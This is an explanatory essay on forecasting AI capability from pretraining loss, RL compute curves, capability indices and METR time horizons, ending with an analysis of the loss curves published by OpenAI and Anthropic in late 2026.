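The results so far come mostly from researchers who were trying to make forecasting work. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how often it works. They separately plotted 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, which had reported that average error over many tasks follows a simple function of loss.

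A task counted as predictable if its score followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss x, such as

$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

which is linear in $e^{cx}$. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, met this standard. On others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped about or showed no trend. A further group had a sudden rise.

The researchers sorted the plots by shape without a numerical cut-off for a close fit, so another team might have sorted some differently. They also counted a task as a misfit if an S-shaped curve described it better than a straight line. The two-step method is designed to handle such tasks, so its failure rate on the 46 must be lower than 61%, but it is unclear how much lower.

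Their results on changing the setup are harder to rebut. They compared models pretrained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, and measured loss on several different texts. When they measured loss on C4, both collections gave the same relation between loss and HellaSwag score. When they measured it on computer code, the models pretrained on C4 seemed to do much better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which collection looked better.

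They then compared ten tasks that Gadre and colleagues and the DataDecide team had both used. Three of them clearly behaved differently in the two studies:

- On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study and followed a clean curve in the other. The studies used different numbers of answer options.
- On MMLU, scores rose in both studies, but the shape and the noise differed greatly.
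- On BoolQ, the DataDecide models showed no trend because their losses covered too narrow a range.

Another test had the wrong answers marked as correct in some versions of the software, and Lourie and colleagues left it out of their analysis.

Defenders of forecasting reply that developers can control the conditions that cause these problems. Krajewski and colleagues kept the data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, excluded runs that scored near chance, and got errors below 6 points on all twelve benchmarks. This reply is convincing for a developer who forecasts its own next model with its own recipe, but less so for tasks in general, because twelve popular benchmarks are probably easier to forecast than a random sample of tasks.

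Hu, Pan and colleagues, who include the three people who wrote the sceptical paper, blame the formulas because they think no simple curve can describe tasks that behave so differently, but a more flexible predictor can. BoolQ remained hard to predict even with NeuNeu, which had an average error of 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for always predicting the average score.

### Equal loss and equal data

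The reversals between C4 and RedPajama suggest that the relation between loss and ability depends on the dataset. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs on the Line* with more than 6,000 checkpoints. They changed one part of the training recipe at a time and checked whether the models still fell on the same curve.

They measured ability by the loss on correct answers instead of accuracy. The relation between two losses followed a shifted power law:

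$$L_y \approx K\,(L_x - E_x)^{\kappa} + E_y$$

Here $L_x$ is the loss on general text, $L_y$ is the loss on a test's correct answers, and each E is the lowest loss a model trained on that data could reach. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer or the network design moved it only a little, even when the researchers replaced a transformer with Mamba, a very different kind of network. Model size, the length of text the model sees at once and the usual training settings made almost no difference.

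Their results for a Llama model with 417 million parameters, trained on about 8 billion tokens of three different datasets, make the point clearly:

| Pretraining data | Average loss on five general texts | Average loss on correct answers, five benchmarks | Loss on correct answers, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
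| The Pile (mixed sources, uncopyrighted part) | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |

The first two models have the same loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages assigns much higher likelihood to the correct answers. The third has the lowest loss on general text but does worse than the first on the benchmarks. Most of the difference between the first two comes from MMLU. On HellaSwag and PIQA, the C4 model is slightly better.

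So a developer can't reuse the second step of an old forecast after changing the pretraining data, but can after changing only the network, at least for correct-answer likelihood. This doesn't necessarily hold for accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, a Mamba model's loss on the correct answers followed the power law closely, but its accuracy never rose above chance.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, build a method on this finding. They argue that researchers who want to improve a network's design while keeping the data fixed don't need to forecast task scores. If one design reaches every loss with less compute than another, it should also reach every ability with less compute, including abilities nobody can predict. When they compared two designs, models with the same loss did about equally well on several easy benchmarks, regardless of design.

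*Small-Scale Experiments* also addresses the first step of a forecast. Many researchers believe that scaling laws break down in models with fewer than about 100 million parameters. The paper attributes this apparent breakdown to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The team fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and varied how many combinations of settings they tried. They saw no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per model size. A law appeared with 64, and with 256 it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million parameters.

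Small models need this search because few combinations work well for them. With 4 million parameters, 7.9% of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1% with 134 million. The search is practical because small models take so little compute to train. If the amount of text grows with the model, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

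However, a law found at small scale may give poor forecasts at much larger scales. The team fitted the Hoffmann formula to several independent samples of 128 small runs. The fits agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales because each sample gave a different estimate of the irreducible term E. At very large scale, the other terms almost vanish, so the forecast is little more than that estimate.

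This affected their comparison of two places to put normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a manageable range. The current standard, which puts the layers before each block, did better at every size they trained. When they gave each design its own irreducible term, the older arrangement was forecast to overtake the standard at some larger size. When they assumed the same term for both, the standard stayed ahead. They could not tell from the data which assumption was right, so they relied on the results near the sizes they had tested.

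This is a serious problem for a two-step forecast, because an error in E carries directly into the predicted loss, and the second step can turn it into an error of many points in the score.

### Forecasts within reinforcement learning

The forecasts above are for pretraining, but developers now spend a growing share of compute on reinforcement learning. OpenAI, for example, used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1. During reinforcement learning, developers can forecast task success from earlier task success, without a proxy.

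Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fit the success rate R with an S-shaped curve in compute:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. This shape was chosen because it gave more stable fits than a power law.

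In their largest test, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems for 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour). They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, leaving out the earliest part, and the second half followed the forecast closely. A larger model, fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours, also followed its curve up to 45,000.

These extrapolations, by factors of two and about three, are short compared with those for pretraining. They are also within one run, where a steady trend is easier to extrapolate. The success rate came from 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems held out from the training set, so the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems.

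The score on the held-back problems was sometimes misleading. When each training step used a small batch of problems, results on outside benchmarks stopped improving early, even though this score kept rising. Larger batches avoided this. In the 100,000 GPU-hour run, results on a separate maths competition improved steadily.

The curves are probably most useful for choosing between training methods. Some methods lead early but have a lower ceiling, so a developer who compared scores after a short run would pick the wrong one. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. When Khatri and colleagues ran one recipe three times, the estimated ceiling varied by about 2 points either way, so a difference of that size between methods is weak evidence that one is better.

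A year later, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler formula in which success rises by the same amount each time compute doubles:

$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}}\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

In this formula, R₀ is the success rate at a reference amount of compute, C_ref. Both formulas fitted the observed part of training almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. An invented example makes it clear why a good fit can't decide between them. Take an S-shaped curve that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and a steepness of 1, and compare it with the straight line that touches it at the midpoint:

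| Compute, relative to the midpoint | S-shaped curve | Straight line in log compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 86.1% |

The forecasts are nearly identical at twice the compute, but at 100 times the compute, one describes a method that has stopped improving and the other a method that is still getting much better. The plateau that would distinguish them usually appears after most developers with limited budgets have stopped training.

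In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, forecasts of maths and average scores were highly reliable up to about twice the compute. Forecasts for coding and planning, where training was noisier, varied more.

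## Capability indices, time horizons and success in real work

A single benchmark is only useful for a while, because weak models all score near chance, strong ones all score near 100%, and the score can climb quickly in between. To compare models released years apart, researchers need a scale that covers a wider range of ability. A capability index pools the results of many benchmarks into one score. A time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can finish.

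### Many S-shaped curves on one scale

Capability indices borrow from item response theory, a set of statistical methods for exams. It estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers. With AI, a model takes the place of the student and a whole benchmark can take the place of a question. A common version of the formula is

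$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where P is the expected score, θ the model's ability and b the benchmark's difficulty, which is the ability at which a model scores 50%. The constant a sets how steeply the score rises around that point. Here are the scores on three invented benchmarks, all with a = 3:

| Ability θ | Easy test (b = 0) | Middle test (b = 2) | Hard test (b = 4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
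| 0 | 50% | 0.2% | practically 0% | 17% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% | 0.01% | 33% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 50% | 0.2% | 50% |
| 3 | 99.99% | 95% | 5% | 67% |
| 4 | practically 100% | 99.8% | 50% | 83% |

Ability rises by the same amount from each row to the next. The middle test alone would show almost no change, then a jump from 5% to 95%, then almost no change again. The average of the three scores rises steadily because one score starts to climb as another levels off.

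A plain average works here because the difficulties are evenly spaced and every model took every test. In practice, few people run new models on old benchmarks, and many old models never attempted the new ones. The formula gets around this. Solving it for ability gives

$$\theta = b + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

A model that scores 95% on the middle test has an ability of 2.98, and one that scores 5% on the hard test has an ability of 3.02. The two models are about equally able, although they have taken no test in common. Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so a computer searches for the values of a, b and θ that best reproduce all the known scores. This works only if some models have taken both tests, because otherwise scores on one can't be compared with scores on the other.

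Ho, Denain and colleagues introduced the best-known index of this kind in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Epoch AI, the research organisation behind it, maintains it as the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI). According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic has an internal version, AECI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies on AECI. OpenAI reports an "OpenAI ECI". METR also has its own index, MCI, and explains the modelling method in an appendix to its November 2026 update. A company can place unreleased models on an internal index, but outsiders can't recompute the index without the underlying scores.

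A capability index can't estimate how hard a benchmark is while every model still scores zero on it, and the curves that forecast scores from loss have a similar limitation. The index becomes much more useful once a few models get partial scores.

### What one point is worth

In the formula, raising θ by 1 multiplies the odds of success, P/(1 − P), by $e^a$, which is about 20 when a = 3. On the middle test, one unit of ability raises the success rate by 45 percentage points if it starts at 5% (to 50%), but by fewer than 5 points if it starts at 95% (to 99.8%). The same unit also adds more on a benchmark with a steep curve than on one with a shallow curve.

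The size of the unit is arbitrary. If a publisher multiplies every θ and b by 10 and divides every a by 10, the predicted scores stay the same, but a one-point increase now multiplies the odds by only 1.35. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a model that scores 120 on the index is not 20% more capable than one that scores 100.

In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) goes further and argues that AI capability has no interval scale at all. One degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, whereas a one-point gain on an index has no such fixed meaning. This seems right, because one could replace θ with $e^θ$ and rewrite the formula to match, which would turn a straight line of progress into an exponential one without changing the predicted scores. Comparing rates on one index still shows how quickly models pass benchmarks of increasing difficulty, but not whether the later gains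 are as large as the earlier ones in any other sense.

### What one dimension leaves out

Suppose two models take a maths test and a programming test, and both tests have a = 3 and b = 2. The first model scores 95% on maths and 5% on programming, and the second does the reverse. An index gives both models an ability of 2 and predicts 50% on each test, so all four predictions are wrong by 45 percentage points.

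Larger models tend to be better at everything, and this may be most of what a single capability index captures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard of open models and found that the usual statistical methods extract one dominant factor, which appears to represent model size. Kearns's alternative statistical model, in which size influences several separate abilities and these influence the scores, predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fit more accurately than an existing method based on scaling laws. An index is therefore probably better for ranking models of very different sizes than for comparing two models of similar size with different training.

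An index also depends on which benchmarks it includes. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and maths, where a computer can check the answers, and warned that progress in other work may not have sped up. An index made up mostly of such tests would make this look like a gain in general ability. Like average loss, a smooth index can also hide a sudden change in one dangerous skill.

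### Ability measured in hours

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that the ECI isn't tied to anything outside the benchmarks. This lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes its scores hard to interpret. METR's time horizon instead ties ability to human working time. GPT-4's 50% time horizon is about 4 minutes, so it completes about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes.

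To estimate a horizon, METR does the following:

1. It writes tasks with clear instructions and an automatic scorer, and times skilled people attempting them, typically about four attempts per task.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks it has no valid timing and uses an expert's value.
3. It runs each model on the same tasks several times and records how often it succeeds. The time the model takes doesn't count.
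4. For each model, it fits a curve of success against human time and reads off where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where t is the human time, h the 50% horizon and β the steepness. This is the item response formula with the log of human time in place of difficulty. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the same curve to a collection of maths puzzles.

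*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80%. These estimates imply a logistic slope (β) of about 0.81, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance of success on an 8-hour task.

*Clarifying limitations of time horizon* (METR, 2026) explains that the time horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, and that models usually finish much faster than people do. People often mistake the horizon for the length of time an AI can work alone.

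Unlike a benchmark score, a time horizon has no upper limit. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can finish, so the horizon grows exponentially if the error rate falls by the same proportion every year.

The figures above are for software and research tasks. METR found similar horizons in maths, but they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. The method fails on some kinds of work because the time a task takes people doesn't predict whether a model will succeed. OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, whose prices should roughly follow the hours they take, and found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate.

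### Equal multiples of task length

METR's formula assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount with each doubling of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models by allowing the relation between task length and difficulty to be curved. The relation was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for the models than a 3-minute one. A model therefore needs far less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

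To test whether the bend was real, they fitted the curves to some families of tasks and predicted results on the others. Their estimates were more accurate than those of a straight-line version on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. The two methods give nearly the same results for the strongest models, so the finding changes the account of past progress more than the estimates for current models.

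Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. Once rescaled, these estimates matched METR's published horizons with an R² of 0.996, more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own corrected horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to be a good record of ability on this set of tasks, even where the labels in minutes are misleading. It is unknown whether the line stays straight beyond the longest tasks in the data, which take about 30 hours.

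### Too few long tasks

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) doubled the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more, but only to 31. METR had measured human completion times for just 5 of these and estimated the rest. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When a model passes nearly everything, the few long tasks it fails determine the task length at which its estimated success rate falls to 50%.

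Time horizon estimates for the most capable models rest on so little data that small decisions about method can affect them a lot. The new set of tasks raised the estimate for GPT-5 from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered the one for a version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

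The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in them as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the growth rate is much better established than any one model's horizon.

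METR published new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the update includes much longer tasks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish some that take a person about a working week.

METR also added tasks that software cannot score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers then assessed. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

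METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, yet METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models have evidently improved, but a time horizon in hours doesn't describe the improvement well. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

### How reliable an agent has to be

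METR reports the 50% time horizon because a success curve is easiest to locate at that point. Whether 50% is enough for a user depends on how hard the work is to check and how serious the mistakes are. Suppose a job takes a person 60 minutes, instructing an agent takes 5 minutes, and the person does the job by hand whenever a check finds a failure. In the last row of the table, nobody checks and each mistake takes 10 hours to fix.

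| Situation | 50% success | 80% success | 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 10 minutes | 45 min | 27 min | 16 min |
| Checking takes 40 minutes | 75 min | 57 min | 46 min |
| No checking, mistakes cost 10 hours | 305 min | 125 min | 11 min |

An agent that fails half the time still saves 15 minutes per job if its work is quick to check, but wastes 15 minutes if checking is slow. With slow checking, even an 80% success rate barely breaks even. Without a check, the agent needs a success rate of about 91% to be worth using, or about 98% if a mistake wastes 50 hours. METR's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* also mentions a level of 98% or more for some tasks where reliability is critical and the results are hard to verify.

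Tasks that meet these standards are much shorter. Extending GPT-5's curve puts its 90% horizon at about 9 minutes and its 99% horizon at about 30 seconds. The 99% figure is only an illustration, since METR considers 99% horizons impossible to estimate with existing tests. Estimating them would take around 300 highly varied tasks in every band of task length, which agrees with the 3/n rule for a 1% failure rate. Almost none of the tasks could be faulty, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

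Even the 80% horizon is less reliable than it looks. METR's curve has two parameters, so it can't fit the top and bottom of the success range separately. When a model improves on very long tasks, the curve can flatten, which may lower the 80% horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argues that the published 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

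### Tasks that developers hand to agents

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that introduced the time horizon, admitted that its relation to real-world impact was unclear. Much better data appeared in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed tasks that the company's researchers had given them, without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the rates:

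| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

This is rapid progress, but the tasks changed between March and October. Researchers may have learned which jobs an agent can handle, which would raise the success rate even if the agents stayed the same. They may also have tried harder jobs as the agents improved, which would hide part of the gain. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, which means running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

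In a September report also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI had already announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. The two reports are compatible because the intern works under human direction. A person who corrects an agent halfway can rescue an attempt that would count as a failure in the November figures.

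Anthropic measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads, which The Rundown AI reports rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under supervision, and the figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so it isn't directly comparable with OpenAI's 46%.

A METR-style curve through OpenAI's two October success rates gives a rough time horizon of about 2.2 hours at 50% success and about 16 minutes at 80%. This estimate places each group at the middle of its range on a log scale.

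Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, made a more detailed comparison using OpenAI's data and the figures in Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam converted ECI scores into METR horizons to see what benchmarks would predict. At 80% success, the predicted horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A reconstruction of the best horizon of any model on September 1 came to 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

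Naam concludes that the well-known charts badly overstate both what AI can do now and how fast it is improving. Naam also lists three objections that critics have raised:

- **The ECI may be the wrong measure.** This is a reasonable worry, because the conversion adds its own error and the 80% horizon is the less reliable of METR's two figures.
- **Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google.** That could explain part of the 133-fold and 177-fold gaps, but not the 33-fold and 41-fold ones, which compare predictions and results for the same models.
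- **Some of the tasks may be impossible.** METR removes broken tasks from its tests, but a researcher can ask an agent for something that can't be done.

Based on the rough curve above, if 30% of the tasks in each group were impossible, the 80% horizon on the rest would be about 78 minutes instead of 16. That would reduce the gap from 33-fold to about 7-fold, and the remaining gap would still need an explanation.

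METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. The people METR timed were new to the code in each task, and METR acknowledges that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher two hours might take one of METR's testers much longer, so OpenAI's horizon would be longer in METR's units, though it's hard to say by how much.

Even so, there is very likely a gap between models' test results and their success in real work. OpenAI reports, according to Newsroom America, that its models do worse on tasks from employees than on the easier-to-check tasks in METR's original set. METR's tasks are self-contained and well defined, while real jobs often depend on knowledge of a large project and on unstated preferences. Companies also train their models extensively on problems that a program can mark, so tests with automatic marking will tend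 to overstate their ability. A real job may also combine several smaller ones, and Zhao cites work by Li and colleagues that found a model was less accurate on each of several independent subtasks when it had to do them together.

Naam's figures are therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon is not the length of job that someone can safely hand over to a model. They are weaker evidence about the rate of progress, because the tasks changed between March and October. The success rates in October were two to almost three times those in March, but it is hard to tell how much of that increase came from better models.

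### Accepted code and time saved

Work that passes an automatic test may still go unused. METR showed models' bug fixes from SWE-bench to the people who maintain the software, and they rejected about half of those that had passed the tests, for poor code quality and for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If that share held for a model with a score of 80%, about 40% of its attempts would end in an accepted fix. emptysqua.re's *Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* argues that having a reliable test of correctness is the most important factor in long tasks, and that ordinary software work often lacks one.

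AI-generated work may not save time even when people accept it. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* notes that experienced developers were 19% slower with AI tools in METR's 2025 trial. The models dated from early 2025, so the result is a poor guide to current tools, but it shows that models with rising benchmark scores can still slow skilled people down.

METR has since collected more data on developers' speed, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) also describes automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts. To turn a time horizon into an estimate of time saved, researchers would need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and finishing the work by hand. Doubling the horizon wouldn't halve that time, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take people longer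 to sort out.

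## What the loss curves of OpenAI and Anthropic show

Capability indices and time horizons describe finished models, after post-training. Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely compare them with the pretraining loss of the same models, because the leading companies kept their loss figures private. On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, and of one internal model that the company had not released. Anthropic replied on 4 December. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, added Anthropic's own loss curve and compared the loss of several models with their scores on a capability index. (This is the same Kaplan who led the 2020 work on scaling laws.)

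### From loss to probability

OpenAI measured all its models on the same held-out code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the values Pachocki gives: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a later model that started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

OpenAI's chart uses natural logs, as Raschka notes, so the typical probability a model assigns to the right token is e raised to the power of minus the loss. If the chart used base 2, GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 would mean a typical probability of 50%.

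| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Later model | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |

"Typical" here means the geometric mean, which doesn't show how much tokens differ in difficulty. Much of a program consists of brackets, repeated names and stock phrases that even a weak model can predict. Suppose a model gives a probability of 90% to three tokens in every four, and the fourth is hard. The model gives the hard tokens a probability of about 3.6% at a loss of 0.91, and about 6.6% at a loss of 0.76. A rise in the typical probability from 40% to 47% can therefore mean that the probability of hard tokens nearly doubles. The gains also multiply over a passage, so a fall in loss of 0.15 per token makes a model about 3.3 million times more likely to reproduce a given 100 tokens of real code.

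Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, which is about where the typical probability reaches 50%. There is little basis for judging this forecast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on this scale. Du and colleagues' loss thresholds had the same problem.

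### A sevenfold change in slope

In their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures, leaving out the internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A model that typically gives the right token a 40% probability would reach 41% after a year at the earlier rate and 47% at the later one. Other ways of fitting the trend put the later rate at between about four and ten times the earlier one, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

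The range is probably wide in part because the earlier part of the curve is not very straight. Loss dropped by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 (about 0.004 a year) between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. Starting the trend at GPT-4 therefore gives a flatter line and a sharper break than starting it at GPT-3.5. Don't Worry About the Vase concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning models, apart from GPT-4.5, which was larger.

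Part of the break could also come from how OpenAI measured loss. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one tokenizer and GPT-4o another, and the chart may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.96 in the new units. GPT-4o, at about 0.904, would then be clearly better than GPT-4, and the years before 2026 would look less flat.

A change of tokenizer probably can't explain the whole break, though. If the model predicted the code no better, the new tokenizer would have to split it into about 18% more tokens to lower the loss from 0.90 to 0.76. GPT-4o's tokenizer has a larger vocabulary than its predecessor, which usually means fewer tokens.

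The set of held-out code is small, as OpenAI admits, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this possible but unlikely. Size alone may not matter much, because every model predicted the same code and an unusually hard passage would raise all their losses. The narrow range of the text is more worrying. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code that resembles its own, their loss on this set would fall faster than their loss on other text. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training data shifts the relation between loss and ability, so such a fall might be weak evidence of general ability. Results on a second text, such as ordinary prose, would help show whether the trend extends beyond OpenAI's code.

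### Two years of work arriving at once

If the break is real, it may be a one-off. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation, that OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary improvements and used computing power already available for them. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw does not claim that this explanation is certain.

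The numbers are compatible with it. A fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 between GPT-4 and November 2026 averages about 0.04 a year, a quarter of METR's rate after the break. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, and Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.5, a later model, has a similar one. OpenAI could therefore reach this level before the break by training a larger model. The curve depends partly on which sizes of model the company chose to release, as well as on how good its methods were.

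A backlog eventually runs out, and loss would then fall more slowly again. Nine months of data are too few to tell whether this will happen, although the internal model that METR left out of its fit has an even lower loss.

It would help to know how much compute each model used. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, as in the scaling laws, but OpenAI's chart has only dates. Outsiders also don't know the irreducible loss for this code. By the corrected Hoffmann formula, using ten times the compute to train a model like Chinchilla removes about a third of the loss that could still be removed. If the same were true here, the fall from 0.90 to 0.76 would be equivalent to the following increases in compute:

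| Assumed irreducible loss | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.5 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 34 times |

So the same drop could represent a modest advance or a very large one. Better recipes may have produced much of it.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Kaplan's main complaint about loss is that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, Kaplan compared loss with scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. A Japanese news site, in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), gives the figures:

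| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |

The losses of the Claude models come from different text, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

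GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index rose by 14 points per year after the first reasoning models appeared. If a point represents about the same improvement on both indices, 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress at that rate.

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but only the third-highest score. Across the four, the correlation between loss and score is close to zero. But Kaplan chose these examples to make a point, so they can't be used to estimate the correlation among frontier models in general.

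Outsiders can partly check these scores against Epoch AI's index, which puts o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. The gap there is 4.4 points instead of 6.5, which is still a real improvement for two models with almost the same loss.

According to Techkoll, Kaplan's explanation is that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly increased capability while barely changing loss. This makes sense because loss measures how well a model predicts existing text, whereas o3 can write thousands of tokens of its own reasoning before it answers. OpenAI says such reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity.

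The nearly identical losses also suggest that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 started from the same pretrained model or closely related ones. If so, Kaplan's comparison is close to a controlled experiment on post-training. It is strong evidence that post-training can greatly increase capability, but it doesn't test how well loss predicts capability when post-training stays the same.

### Loss as a lower bound

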